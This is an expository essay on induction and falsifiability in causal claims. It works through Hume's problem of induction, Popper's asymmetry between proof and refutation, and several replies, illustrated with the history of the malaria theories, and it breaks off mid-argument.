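# Induction and falsifiability in causal claims

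## What the thesis says and the terms it uses

A causal claim states that one kind of event causes another, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". According to a well-known thesis in the philosophy of science, no amount of agreement with observation proves such a claim, but contrary evidence can refute it, so people should accept it only until something does. The thesis rests on the ideas of induction and falsifiability. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it.

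*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an example of how a correct prediction can mislead. Someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria tests the idea by draining the swamps in some areas, leaving them alone in others, and comparing malaria rates among the residents. The rates fall where the swamps were drained, as predicted, but the claim is false. Mosquitoes carry malaria, and draining a swamp leaves them fewer places to breed.

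This test had a comparison group and a prediction made in advance, and the prediction came true. But anyone who blamed mosquitoes would have predicted the same fall.

The real history is similar to the example. According to *History of the discovery of the malaria parasites and their vectors*, people believed for more than 2,500 years that vapours rising from swamps caused malarial fevers. They had evidence for this, since from Roman times onwards people noticed that fevers were less intense in well-drained areas, as *Evidence and strategies for malaria prevention and control* recounts. The false belief gave people a reason to drain swamps, which *The Global Health System* lists among the old control measures that sometimes worked although the thinking behind them was often wrong.

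Even the evidence gathered for mosquitoes did not clearly distinguish that explanation from bad air. *Bad air, amulets and mosquitoes* (Hempelmann and Krafts, 2013) reprints a list of 19 facts that the American physician Albert King had assembled by 1883 in favour of mosquitoes. The list includes, for example, that malaria is most common around swamps and marshes, and that the danger is greatest at night and near the ground. A vapour seeping out of wet, rotting soil would explain much of this about as well. The fact that gauze veils and mosquito nets stop the disease is harder to explain by bad air, because gauze lets air through.

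Later investigators designed tests based on that difference. *A Mosquito-Proof Dwelling-House* (1900) describes a plan for two doctors, Sambon and Low, to spend June to October in the most malarious part of the Roman Campagna, sleeping in a hut with wire gauze over its openings. The gauze would let in the night air but keep out insects, so the two explanations predicted different results. In the same year Patrick Manson, a specialist in tropical diseases, arranged for infected mosquitoes to be sent from Rome to London, where there was no malaria, and his son let them bite his hand. *The Mosquito-Malarial Fever and Quinine* (1901) reports that the son developed malarial fever and that the parasite was found in his blood. This showed that malaria could arise with no swamp nearby, but it did not by itself show that swamp gas was harmless, since a disease can have more than one cause.

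### Three claims that can come apart

People usually state the thesis in one breath, which hides the fact that it makes three claims:

1. No proof: observations that agree with a general causal claim, however many there are, never prove it.
2. Possible refutation: observations can contradict such a claim and so show that it is false.
3. Acceptance until refutation: it is reasonable to accept such a claim while it stands unrefuted, and to give it up once evidence refutes it.

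Even if observation never proves a causal claim, it may never conclusively refute one either, because a defender can always change a definition or add an assumption to explain away a bad result. The philosopher Karl Popper admitted in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book he first published in 1934, that such escapes are logically possible. He proposed, as a rule of method rather than logic, that scientists should refuse to use them.

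A claim that can be refuted can sometimes also be proved. *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (Norton, 2002) repeats a nineteenth-century example from the logician W. S. Jevons, that all the known planets move round the sun from west to east. An astronomer can prove this by checking every known planet, and a single one moving the other way would have refuted it. A claim cannot be proved this way if it covers more cases than anyone can check, as "swamp gas causes malaria" does.

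The claim that people should accept causal claims until they are refuted differs from the other two because it concerns what people ought to do. A cautious person could agree that causal claims are refutable and unprovable and still conclude that people should suspend judgement, or believe each claim only as firmly as the evidence warrants. A claim that nobody has tested is also unrefuted, but that hardly seems a reason to accept it. Popper called a theory "corroborated" only so long as it withstands detailed and severe tests and no other theory supersedes it, which is a stricter condition than being unrefuted. The "therefore" in the thesis needs an extra premise of this kind, which logic alone does not supply.

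### Kinds of reasoning and kinds of statement

*The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as deductively valid when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. For example, if all human beings are mortal and Madonna is a human being, then Madonna must be mortal. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. In the thesis, a proof is a valid argument whose premises are also true. A proof's conclusion is certain, but like the conclusion of any deduction, it contains nothing that was not already in the premises, at least implicitly.

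Induction draws a conclusion that goes beyond its premises, so the premises can be true and the conclusion false. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people so far. They may infer by induction that the next similar loaf will nourish them, which is a claim about a new case, or that bread of this sort generally does, which is a general claim.

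Norton points out that when people have seen many A's followed by B's, they infer not only that A's are always followed by B's but also that A's cause B's, although they have observed only the sequence. In the swamp example, "Where people drain swamps, malaria falls" was a fairly good generalisation, but the explanation for it was wrong. A causal claim can therefore be false even when the pattern behind it holds. "All swans are white", the stock example in discussions of induction, can't be false in this way, because it is false only if a swan of another colour exists.

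That statement is universal because it concerns every member of an unlimited class. An existential statement is a claim only that at least one thing of some kind exists, without a specified place or time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "Unicorns exist" and points out that failing to find a unicorn here does not rule out a unicorn somewhere else. A singular statement is about a particular thing or event, for example "this swan is white" or "malaria rates in this district fell last year". Reports of observations and experiments take this form.

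Causal claims come in two kinds, and neither fits that scheme neatly. A general causal claim, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", links kinds of events. It does not mean that every smoker gets lung cancer, although it looks universal. Rothman and Greenland stress that smoking is not sufficient for the disease, since it acts together with other factors, such as genetic susceptibility, that some smokers lack. They call each such factor a component cause. So a healthy ninety-year-old smoker is not a counterexample to "smoking causes lung cancer" in the way that a black swan is a counterexample to "all swans are white".

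A singular causal claim links particular events. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently damages their balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. "The head injury was a cause of this fracture" can be true even though most head injuries lead to no fracture. By Rothman and Greenland's definition, it means that without the injury the fracture would not have happened when it did, other conditions being the same. This goes beyond a singular statement such as "the person fell on the ice", which a bystander could report, because nobody can see what would have happened without the injury.

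### Two forms of argument

Let H be a claim under test and O an observation that must follow if H is true. Logicians call the following form modus tollens, and it is valid:

- If H, then O. Not O. So, not H.
- If H were true, O would be true as well; O is false, so H cannot be true.

A second form looks much like it and is invalid. Its name is affirming the consequent:

- If H, then O. O. So, H.
- Something other than H can bring O about, so O can be true while H is false.

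The swamp test has this second form. H is "swamp gas causes malaria", and O is "malaria falls where people drain the swamps". If O follows from H, both premises were true and the conclusion was false, and one such case shows that the form is invalid. Repeating the experiment in a hundred more districts would not have made the inference valid, because draining the swamps would have removed the mosquitoes there too.

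If the rates had stayed level, modus tollens would have applied, and its conclusion would have been as secure as its premises. One of those premises is "If H, then O", but in practice H alone seldom implies O. The person draining the swamps also has to assume, for example, that no gas drifts in from the next valley. Popper's account of testing includes such assumptions. He says scientists deduce predictions from a theory together with other statements they already accept.

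### What "not proved" leaves open

The 1901 report on Manson's experiment ended by calling the mosquito explanation "what was once a theory, and which is now a certainty". That was fair enough as ordinary speech but not as logic, because the experiment had the same form as the swamp test. If mosquitoes carry malaria, a man bitten by infected mosquitoes may well fall ill. The volunteer fell ill, but it does not strictly follow that mosquitoes carry malaria. Manson's evidence was much better than the swamp test's because there were few other explanations. London had no malaria, the volunteer had never been exposed to the disease, and his blood contained the same parasite as that of the Roman patient the mosquitoes had fed on. A true claim and a false one can both rest on an invalid form of argument and still differ enormously in the strength of their evidence.

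A claim can be known without being proved, unless knowledge requires certainty, which few people demand of it in daily life. Norton lists things that people knew from repeated experience long before anyone could explain them, such as that green plants need light to grow and that drying or salting preserves food. A claim can also be unproved without being doubtful. Rothman and Greenland hold that proof is impossible in every empirical science, and they also write that cigarette smoking "is not seriously doubted" as a cause of cardiovascular disease. These positions are consistent because doubt needs some reason for thinking the claim might actually be wrong, and the bare logical possibility of error, which is the same for every claim about the world, is not such a reason.

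"Unsupported" means something different from "unproven" or "false". In 1735 the botanist Carl Linnaeus proposed that tiny particles of clay caused intermittent fevers because, as Hempelmann and Krafts relate, he had found that the fevers were most frequent in the parts of Sweden where clay was common. The third-century physician Quintus Serenus Sammonicus told feverish patients to wear the word "abracadabra" round their necks for nine days. Neither man had proof and both were wrong, but Linnaeus at least had geographical evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to describe that advantage. Many say that the evidence made the clay hypothesis more probable. Popper allowed that passing a test can support a theory for the time being, but denied that it makes the theory even probable.

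These distinctions matter because people often dismiss an unwelcome causal claim by saying that it has not been proved. Rothman and Greenland complain that epidemiologists are often told that proof is impossible in their field, as though it were possible in laboratory science. But experiments do not prove causal claims either, and their results may be contradictory or impossible to reproduce, as in Rothman and Greenland's example of cold fusion. If no causal claim in any science has been proved, lack of proof is not a special fault of the claim that smoking causes cancer.

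### Where the thesis comes from

The worry about proof is ancient. Norton quotes the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who objected that anyone who surveys only some cases may miss a contrary one, and that nobody can survey them all. Francis Bacon complained in *Novum Organum* (1620) that induction by simple enumeration, which only counts favourable cases, is "exposed to danger from one contradictory instance". He wanted a better kind of induction that would exclude the alternatives before reaching its conclusion. Hume went further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), arguing that no reasoning can justify the step from observed to unobserved cases without assuming what it sets out to show. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers debated induction well before Hume, although textbooks often credit him with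 discovering the problem. The encyclopedia adds that he rarely used the word, and that hardly anyone before the twentieth century thought he had raised a special "problem of induction". In 1934 Popper accepted Hume's negative conclusion and added that a single observation can contradict a universal statement which no number of observations could establish. He therefore described science without induction, in which scientists propose bold claims, deduce predictions from them, and keep the claims that have so far passed severe tests.

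## Why past experience cannot prove a causal claim

Nobody can tell what a thing will cause just by looking at it. Hume illustrates this in the *Enquiry* with Adam, who has perfect powers of reason but no experience. Adam could see that water is clear and runs freely, but he could not have known from this that he might drown in it. The same is true of familiar events. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, nothing in the look of the balls rules out both stopping dead, or the first rolling straight back. People feel sure that the second ball will move because they have seen impact cause motion many times, although they imagine they could have worked this out the first time. Hume asks what reasoning, if any, takes them from the cases they have seen to the ones they have not.

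### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, argued that no reasoning does this, and he gave a shorter version in the *Enquiry*. The steps run roughly as Henderson reconstructs them:

1. When people infer an effect from a cause, or a general causal claim from its instances, they go beyond anything they have observed.
2. In doing so they rely on the uniformity principle, that cases nobody has observed resemble the cases people have observed.
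3. Only two kinds of argument could support this principle: demonstrative arguments, which use reason alone, and probable arguments, which draw on experience.
4. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody could deny without contradiction.
5. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, because a change in the course of nature is conceivable.
6. Every probable argument already assumes the uniformity principle.
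7. An argument that assumes a principle cannot support it.
8. So no argument supports the uniformity principle, and no reasoning leads from past experience to the causal conclusion.

Hume imagines something falling from the clouds that looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Nobody expects either, but thought alone cannot rule them out, as it can a four-sided triangle. Reason by itself therefore cannot establish that nature will go on as before.

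Appealing to past experience is circular because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the very point in dispute. Nature may have been uniform so far, and people who counted on this may have done well, but these facts concern only observed cases. A gambler who always expects luck to reverse could similarly argue that this policy is due to succeed because it has failed every time. If this kind of defence works equally well for expecting patterns to continue and for expecting them to reverse, it supports neither policy.

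If "demonstrative" meant "deductive", step 4 would be false, as Henderson points out, because a deductive argument can have a conclusion that anyone could deny without contradiction. For example, "All the coins in this box are silver, and this coin is in the box, so this coin is silver." Henderson therefore takes demonstrative reasoning to mean reasoning that does not appeal to observation, and probable reasoning to mean reasoning that does.

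Henderson's reconstruction also includes the premise that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning supports it. With that premise, Hume's conclusion is that causal inferences are unjustified, though some recent commentators doubt that Hume meant to go so far. The view that experience never proves a causal claim does not need this premise, so it can be true even if inductive inferences are perfectly reasonable.

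### Could a better premise turn the inference into a proof?

Adding the uniformity principle to the premises does not solve the problem, because a principle strong enough to make every inference from observed to unobserved cases valid is false. "All observed swans are white, and unobserved swans resemble observed ones, so all swans are white" is a valid argument, but Europeans who had seen only white swans would have reached a false conclusion by using it, because Australia had black ones. A weaker principle, that nature is uniform in some respects, may well be true, but it leaves open whether the colour of swans is one of those respects. Hume was aware of this difficulty, and remarked that eggs look as alike as anything can, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

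Because of such doubts about the principle, philosophers often state the argument without it. We can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf of bread will fail to nourish, so no demonstration can show that it will nourish. Henderson cautions that the charge of circularity needs more careful handling in this version. But the point about conceivability still holds, and it is enough to show that a record of nourishing loaves entails nothing about the next one.

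Past experience cannot prove a causal claim even if we appeal to a power behind the regularity. Someone might argue that bread nourishes people because it has a power to do so, that we can infer this power from past meals, and that nourishment must follow wherever the power is present. Hume grants for the sake of argument that producing an effect implies having a power, but he replies that we can infer from past meals only that those loaves had the power at that time. The next loaf has the same colour and texture, but only experience links that colour and texture to the same power. If someone answers that like objects have always had like powers, Hume asks why they extend that experience to new objects, and the same question arises each time they answer.

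Hume's reply still holds even though modern science has found many of the hidden structures he thought people would never see. Investigators know that malaria is common near mosquitoes, and they also know which parasite the mosquitoes carry. The claim that mosquitoes spread malaria is therefore much better supported than it would be by the correlation alone. But "this parasite causes fever" is another general causal claim, and people accept it because of the patients investigators have examined. A known mechanism replaces one causal claim with several more detailed ones, and each of them still goes beyond the observed cases.

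Hume also anticipated the objection that his own behaviour refuted him, since he presumably ate bread without worrying. He thought only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience, and he wrote that he was quite satisfied as an agent. But as a philosopher, he wanted to know what the inference from past experience rested on.

### From regular succession to causation

Even if someone knew that a night came before every day there will ever be, leaving no case unobserved, "night causes day" would still be false. Kail writes in *Hume on Efficient Causation* that critics such as Thomas Reid were quick to use this example against Hume. Night and day seem to fit Hume's definition of a cause as an object that comes before another and next to it, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second.

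Past experience falls short of proving a general causal claim in two ways. First, we have observed only some cases, and the uniformity principle is meant to justify extending what we found in them to the rest. Second, we observe only that one event regularly follows another, and the uniformity principle cannot establish that the first causes the second. Even if nature is perfectly uniform and day always follows night, night does not cause day.

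John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), tried to close the second gap with a stricter definition of cause. He held that an effect must follow its cause both invariably and unconditionally, whatever else may be the case. Day follows night only if the sun rises. If the sun stopped rising, night might last forever, and if the sun never set, there would be daylight with no night before it. Mill insisted that people know this from experience, because every clear sunrise and sunset is in effect an experiment showing that daylight depends on the sun.

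Mill's condition that the effect must follow "whatever else may be the case" explains well why people call the sun, and not the night, the cause of day. Polar summers support it, since the sun stays up for weeks and daylight lasts as long. But the condition makes a causal claim harder to establish, because it covers circumstances that nobody has observed and many that will never arise. Mill accepted this consequence. He wrote that if experience leaves room for the possibility that the known cases do not represent all possible cases, people do not call the earlier event the cause, because they are not sure that the effect would always follow it. By that standard, a careful person could never be completely sure of any cause.

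Hume included a similar idea in the *Enquiry*. After defining a cause by regular succession, he added, as if restating the definition, that if the first object had not existed, the second never would have either. The two definitions are not equivalent, because night comes before every day, yet there would still have been day without the night as long as the sun was shining. Rothman and Greenland's definition of a singular cause, as in the example of the head injury and the broken hip, has the same form as Hume's addition. Both raise the difficulty that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Comparing groups that differ in only one respect is a partial substitute, provided no confounder separates them.

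### What repetition adds

If people never see a connection between cause and effect, it is puzzling that they have the idea of one. When one ball hits another, they see only the first ball move and then the second. Hume writes that events seem "conjoined, but never connected". Seeing more collisions should not help, because each is just like the first. Hume adds in *Of the idea of necessary connexion* that the collisions do not affect each other either, so the impact he sees today would have happened without the one he saw a year ago.

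Hume concludes that repetition changes only the observer. After enough collisions, the mind passes automatically from seeing the first ball to expecting the second to move. People feel this transition and mistake the feeling for something in the balls. Necessity, he writes, is "something, that exists in the mind, not in objects". He expects readers to find this outrageous and to object that causes would still operate if there were no minds to think about them. He agrees that events would still follow one another regularly, and denies only that people have any idea of a further tie between them.

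Scholars still disagree about how much Hume was claiming. On one reading, Kail explains, causation in the world is just regular succession, and anything more is a projection of the observer's expectations. On another, regular succession is all that people can understand of causation, but there may be more to it. The first reading removes the gap between succession and causation by definition, but it also makes night the cause of day unless someone amends the definition. On the second, the gap is real, and people cannot observe what lies beyond succession. On both readings, a causal claim about an unlimited number of cases remains unproved.

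The mental transition also answers Hume's original question of what, if not reasoning, leads people from past cases to expectations about the future. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume calls it custom or habit, and argues for it by comparing it with reason. A geometer learns as much about circles from one circle as from all the circles in the universe. But nobody who had seen only one body move after being struck would conclude that every other body does, though people do conclude this after seeing a thousand. Since the thousandth case is just like the first, the difference must come from something that repetition can strengthen, such as habit.

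People sometimes draw a causal conclusion from a single experiment, which is a difficulty for Hume's view that such conclusions come from habit. Manson infected only one volunteer, for example, and many readers were convinced. Hume's reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the *Treatise*, is that one careful experiment can be enough because people also rely on a more general belief, supported by "millions" of experiments, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. Habit accounts for the general belief, and the single experiment only supplies a new case for it.

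Habit explains why people expect bread to nourish them, but it doesn't justify the expectation. Popper cited Bertrand Russell's example of a person whose mental habits don't follow the rules of induction. If the only defence of those rules is that human minds work that way, we can call this person unusual but not irrational. Habit also supports bad causal claims as readily as good ones. For example, people who lived near swamps saw fever and foul air together for centuries and came to associate them strongly.

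However, Hume did not treat all habits as equal. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he gives rules for judging causes, one of which is that when two similar objects have different effects, the difference must come from some way in which the objects differ. Comparing people who slept behind gauze with neighbours who breathed the same air without it would apply this rule. According to the encyclopedia, those pages show hardly any sign of inductive scepticism. So Hume seems to have thought that people can tell better causal inferences from worse ones, although no argument guarantees the uniformity on which even the best ones depend.

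### Popper's regress

Popper restated Hume's argument in terms of a principle of induction, a statement that would put inductive inferences into logically acceptable form. He argued that this principle cannot be a truth of logic, because inductive inferences would then be deductive and there would be no problem to solve. So it is a statement about the world, which someone could deny without contradiction. It is also a universal statement, and the principle was supposed to explain how people can know universal statements from experience. If they know the principle itself from experience, they must have inferred it by induction. That inference needs a second, higher-order principle, the second needs a third, and so on. Introducing a new principle each time avoids the circular reasoning Hume objected to, which relies on the principle to justify itself, but the series never reaches a principle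 that already has support.

Popper argued that settling for probability instead of certainty does not solve the problem of induction. Many people, including the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, have blamed the problem on the demand for certainty. Reichenbach wrote that induction serves to decide how probable a statement is, since science can reach neither truth nor falsity. But suppose that 99 out of 100 loaves have nourished people, and someone concludes that the next loaf is 99 per cent likely to do so. This conclusion is about a loaf outside the sample, so it needs a principle connecting samples with new cases, and the regress starts again. Calling that principle merely probable does not help, because someone would then have to justify its probability.

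According to Popper, the defender of induction must accept either the regress or "apriorism", the view that people can know a principle of induction without evidence from experience. His case against the regress is much stronger than his case against apriorism, where he says little more in these opening pages than that Kant's attempt failed. Hume's point about conceivability does not rule out apriorism either. As Henderson observes, it is easy to imagine that the next loaf will be poisonous while also holding that it will very probably be nourishing. Reason alone might therefore show that the loaf will very probably be nourishing, even though it could never prove that it will be. If so, evidence could support a causal claim without proving it. Popper's regress argument leaves that possibility open, but it shows that claims of probability also need to be justified.

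### Replies to the argument

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that reason alone can establish some claims that can be denied without contradiction. Hume had asked how people get the concept of causation from experience. Kant, as Henderson explains, argued instead that people can have experience only because their minds already apply concepts such as causation to it. If that is right, people can know in advance that every event they experience has a cause, even though "some event has no cause" is not a contradiction.

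Of the replies considered here, only Kant's aims at certainty, but even if it worked, it would show only that every event has some cause, not what the cause is. People who blamed malaria on swamp gas and people who blamed it on mosquitoes already agreed that it had a cause. To conclude that mosquitoes carry malaria, an investigator would have to list every possible cause and exclude all the others, and nothing in Kant's principle shows that such a list is complete. Many philosophers also doubt the principle itself. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays, yet physicists can evidently experience such events, which Kant's argument says should be impossible.

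P. F. Strawson accepted that induction cannot be derived from anything more basic. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), he denied that this leaves induction unjustified, and so rejected the further premise in Henderson's reconstruction. He compared induction to the law. People can ask whether a particular regulation is legal and consult the law to find out, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law as a whole is legal, because there is nothing further to consult. Similarly, people can ask whether a particular belief is reasonable and look at the evidence for it. But Strawson argued that proportioning belief to evidence is part of what "reasonable" means, so it makes no sense to ask whether doing so is reasonable.

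An advantage of Strawson's view is that it leaves ordinary criticism of causal claims intact. The swamp test was weak by everyday standards of evidence, whatever one thinks about induction in general. But the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that a definition cannot show that induction is good for anything. A community that made predictions by gazing into crystals might call beliefs formed that way "reasonable", and its members could repeat Strawson's argument word for word. People want to know whether proportioning belief to evidence tends to lead to true beliefs. Strawson agreed that whether induction will continue to succeed is a factual matter that no definition settles. His reply therefore offers a kind of justification but falls far short of a proof.

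Reichenbach took the worry about success more seriously. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he rejected the same premise as Strawson, but for a different reason. He thought a policy can be justified without any reason to believe it will work, as long as it will work whenever any policy would. He compared this to the situation of a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

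His policy is a rule for estimating long-run proportions. If *m* of the first *n* cases have some feature, the rule estimates the long-run proportion as *m*/*n* and corrects the estimate as new cases arrive. If the proportion settles down to some limit *p*, then by the definition of a limit, the estimate will eventually come within any chosen margin of *p*, however small, and stay there. If the proportion never settles down, there is no limit to find and every method fails, so someone who follows the rule loses nothing by it.

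This reasoning is valid and does not assume that nature is uniform, but it justifies far too many rules. Suppose 8 of the first 10 cases have the feature. Reichenbach's rule gives 80 per cent. A rival rule might add 1,000 imaginary cases with the feature and 1,000 without it, which gives about 50 per cent. If all the imaginary cases have the feature, the answer is over 99 per cent. As real cases accumulate, they outweigh the imaginary ones, so all these rules reach the same limit. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was the simplest, but simplicity is a convenience and no evidence that its estimate is nearer the truth after ten cases, or after ten million. Nobody knows how many cases are enough, either. Even a perfect estimate would give only a proportion, such as how often day follows night, and would not identify what causes day.

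Norton objects to the argument earlier, at step 2. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) he denies that inductive inferences all rely on one principle about the uniformity of nature, or on any universal rule. Each relies on facts about its own subject. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius, we can safely infer that all samples do, but if a few samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, we can't infer that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is good. It is good because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

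This reply fits scientific practice better than the others do, and it avoids the uniformity principle, which was either false or too vague to use. But chemists learned about elements by induction too. If each inference needs a local fact that people know through an earlier inference, the regress seems to return. Norton answers that this regress runs back through ordinary pieces of knowledge, each with its own evidence, whereas Popper's ran through ever more general principles that nobody has ever stated. He thinks it is not obvious that such a regress must end badly. A sceptic will say that it must still end in either an unsupported fact or a circle. Norton's reply explains how one inductive conclusion supports another, but not how people could have reached the first one.

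Local facts of this kind, such as the absence of malaria from London, made Manson's single volunteer strong evidence that mosquitoes transmit malaria. Norton's theory explains why, and so justifies the inference, but doesn't prove it. People had learned each of those facts from experience, and if one had been false, the evidence would have been weaker than it looked.

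## Why one counterexample can refute what no number of instances can prove

A single black swan in Australia refuted "all swans are white", which centuries of white swans had never proved. Popper called this an asymmetry and traced it to the logical form of universal statements, which singular statements can contradict but never entail.

A list of a million white swans does not entail that all swans are white, because the next swan could be black without contradicting anything on the list. But if the list includes the report "this bird is a swan, and it is black", it follows by modus tollens that not all swans are white. Popper points out that this is the only strictly deductive inference from singular statements to a conclusion about a universal one, and the conclusion is always that the universal statement is false.

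In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English edition 1959), Popper compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of the conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". A law permits its favourable instances but does not imply that they exist. "All swans are white" and "all swans are black" are therefore compatible, since both would be true if there were no swans.

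Favourable instances can also be easy to find. Suppose an astronomer believes that every planet moves in a circle. Any three points not on a straight line lie on some circle. Three sightings of a planet will therefore almost always fit this belief, whatever the planet's real path, but a fourth can refute it.

### The thread and the weight

Popper's example of a causal explanation is a piece of thread that breaks under a weight. The thread has a tensile strength of 1 lb, and someone hangs 2 lbs from it. In Popper's view, to explain the break causally is to deduce it from a law together with the facts of the case:

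- Law: whenever a thread carries a weight greater than its tensile strength, it breaks.
- Initial condition: the tensile strength of this thread is 1 lb.
- Initial condition: the weight on this thread is 2 lbs.
- Prediction: this thread will break.

The initial conditions describe what people usually call the cause, and the prediction describes the effect. The deduction needs both the law and the conditions. The law alone does not imply that this thread will break, because it does not specify how strong the thread is or what is hanging from it.

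If the thread breaks, the law may still be false, because the next thread might hold. The same is true after a thousand threads have broken. But if this thread holds, the law and the two initial conditions cannot all be true. Working out which of them is false can be difficult, but if we accept that the thread's strength was 1 lb and the weight was 2 lbs, a single thread that holds is enough to refute the law.

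If "tensile strength" means the greatest weight a thread will bear, the law in the example is true by definition. A thread that holds 2 lbs would then show only that its strength had been underestimated. Popper's clearer version, in a footnote, avoids this problem by using two laws. The first is that every thread of a given structure, which depends on its material, thickness and so on, has a characteristic weight above which it breaks. The second is that this weight is 1 lb for threads of structure S1. An investigator can recognise an S1 thread by its structure, without first finding out how much it will bear. One S1 thread that holds 2 lbs therefore contradicts the claim that all S1 threads break above 1 lb.

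### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

Popper called a report that can contradict a law a "basic statement". It is a claim that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, and other people must be able to test it. An example is "An S1 thread is hanging here, unbroken, with 2 lbs on it." "There is no raven in this garden" doesn't qualify, although it is singular and easy to check, because laws deny that certain things exist or happen, and only a report that something does exist or happen can contradict them.

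Popper counts every conceivable report of this form as a basic statement, including false ones and ones that contradict each other. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) gives the example of a report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in a Vienna park between 10 and 11 o'clock on 16 May 1934. The report is false, but he calls it a potential falsifier of "all swans are white" because it contradicts that claim.

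A claim is falsifiable if it is incompatible with at least one basic statement, meaning a statement that a particular observable event occurred. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not falsifiable because it is true whatever the weather does. A self-contradictory claim is at the other extreme, since it is incompatible with every basic statement.

Some universal claims have no potential falsifiers. One of Popper's examples is the causal claim that "all human actions are motivated by self-interest". If a soldier dies to save others, a defender of the claim can suppose that the soldier secretly wanted glory. Someone defending the claim that all swans are white can similarly insist that whiteness is essential to being a swan, so the black birds must be something else. In response, Popper asks anyone who presents a claim as scientific to describe some observations that would lead them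 to give it up.

### Falsifiability and falsification

We can tell by logic alone, without an experiment, whether a claim has potential falsifiers. A falsifiable claim can also be true. Popper's example is Einstein's principle that an object's resistance to acceleration is proportional to its weight in a given gravitational field. Many conceivable measurements would contradict this principle, but very precise tests by physicists such as Loránd Eötvös and Robert Dicke agreed with it.

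Falsification is a decision to reject a claim. Scientists make this decision when they accept a report that contradicts the claim, and they can be wrong about the report. Popper wrote in 1934 that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He later complained that critics had treated this as an objection to his view, when he had said it from the start. A theory can have potential falsifiers even though scientists can never be certain they have refuted it.

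The word "refute" can describe a logical relation or a decision, and the two are easy to confuse. A claim is false if a true report contradicts it. Investigators who accept a contradicting report as true have a reason to reject the claim, but they may later find they were wrong to accept the report.

### Claims that observation can prove but not refute

The reverse is true of existential statements. Finding one white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but no failed search could refute the claim.

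Some causal claims say only that a cause exists. Popper's example is "There is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear." A figure with horns and hooves might conceivably appear after some ceremony, but if none does, a believer can say that the performers left out an essential detail. "Something in swamps causes malaria" is a more sensible claim of the same kind. It could remain true after people rejected swamp gas as the cause, and no failed search for the cause could have refuted it.

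Popper called isolated existential statements "metaphysical", meaning that observation cannot refute them. He did not consider them meaningless or useless, and he thought that some had helped science a great deal. Existential statements can also become testable as part of a larger theory. For example, chemists had looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Those properties gave chemists something more definite to look for than an element that might be anywhere.

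Someone might object that the asymmetry is only a matter of wording. Refuting "all swans are white" means proving "there is a swan that is not white", so people could describe every refutation as a proof. The philosopher Colin McGinn made a similar point against Popper in The New York Review of Books in 2002. He argued that a reason to reject a statement is always a reason to accept its negation, so rational inquiry cannot consist only of rejecting statements.

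Popper had already accepted the premise of this objection, that universal and existential statements mirror each other, and called it trivially true. The asymmetry lies in their relation to singular reports, which can contradict a universal statement but never entail it. He compared this to positive and negative numbers, which mirror each other although only the positive ones have real square roots.

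Rewording a refutation as a proof that something exists does not help to prove a causal law. Laws are useful because they imply so much. "All S1 threads break above 1 lb", together with the weight on a particular thread, explains why that thread broke, while "Some thread has broken" does not. If an S1 thread holds 2 lbs, investigators have proved that such a thread exists, as McGinn would insist, but they have not proved a new law to replace the old one. Similarly, refuting the swamp-gas theory would not have proved that mosquitoes carry malaria.

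### Why "every event has a cause" can be neither proved nor refuted

Popper argued that observation cannot test Kant's principle that every event has a cause. He interpreted it as the claim that every event could be predicted from some true law together with some earlier event. Because the claim covers every event, no number of instances can prove it. It also says that a suitable law and earlier event exist in each case, and failing to find them does not show that there are none, so observation cannot refute it either.

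Observation cannot prove the principle that every event has a cause, because the principle covers every event there will ever be. To refute it, someone would have to report an event that had no cause, but nobody can observe the absence of any suitable law or earlier event. If investigators look for a cause and fail to find one, they cannot tell from the principle whether they lacked skill, the cause is well hidden, or there is no cause.

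The usual theory of radioactive decay conflicts with the principle, but the observed decays are not counterexamples. They show only that nobody has found a cause, and a defender of the principle can always suppose that one exists.

The principle can also be read much more weakly, as saying only that someone could always invent a law from which the event would follow. On this reading it is trivially true. If a thread breaks on a Tuesday, the law "all threads break on Tuesdays" is ridiculous, but together with the fact that it is Tuesday, it implies that the thread breaks.

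Popper excluded the principle of causality from science as metaphysical, without accepting or rejecting it. He replaced it with a methodological rule that scientists should never stop looking for universal laws or trying to explain events causally. A rule is neither true nor false, so it needs no proof, although people can still ask whether it is a good one. Someone who followed this rule after giving up the swamp-gas theory of malaria would keep looking for another cause.

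Not every claim that combines "every" with "some" is beyond refutation. Popper compares two statements about positive whole numbers that differ only in one sign:

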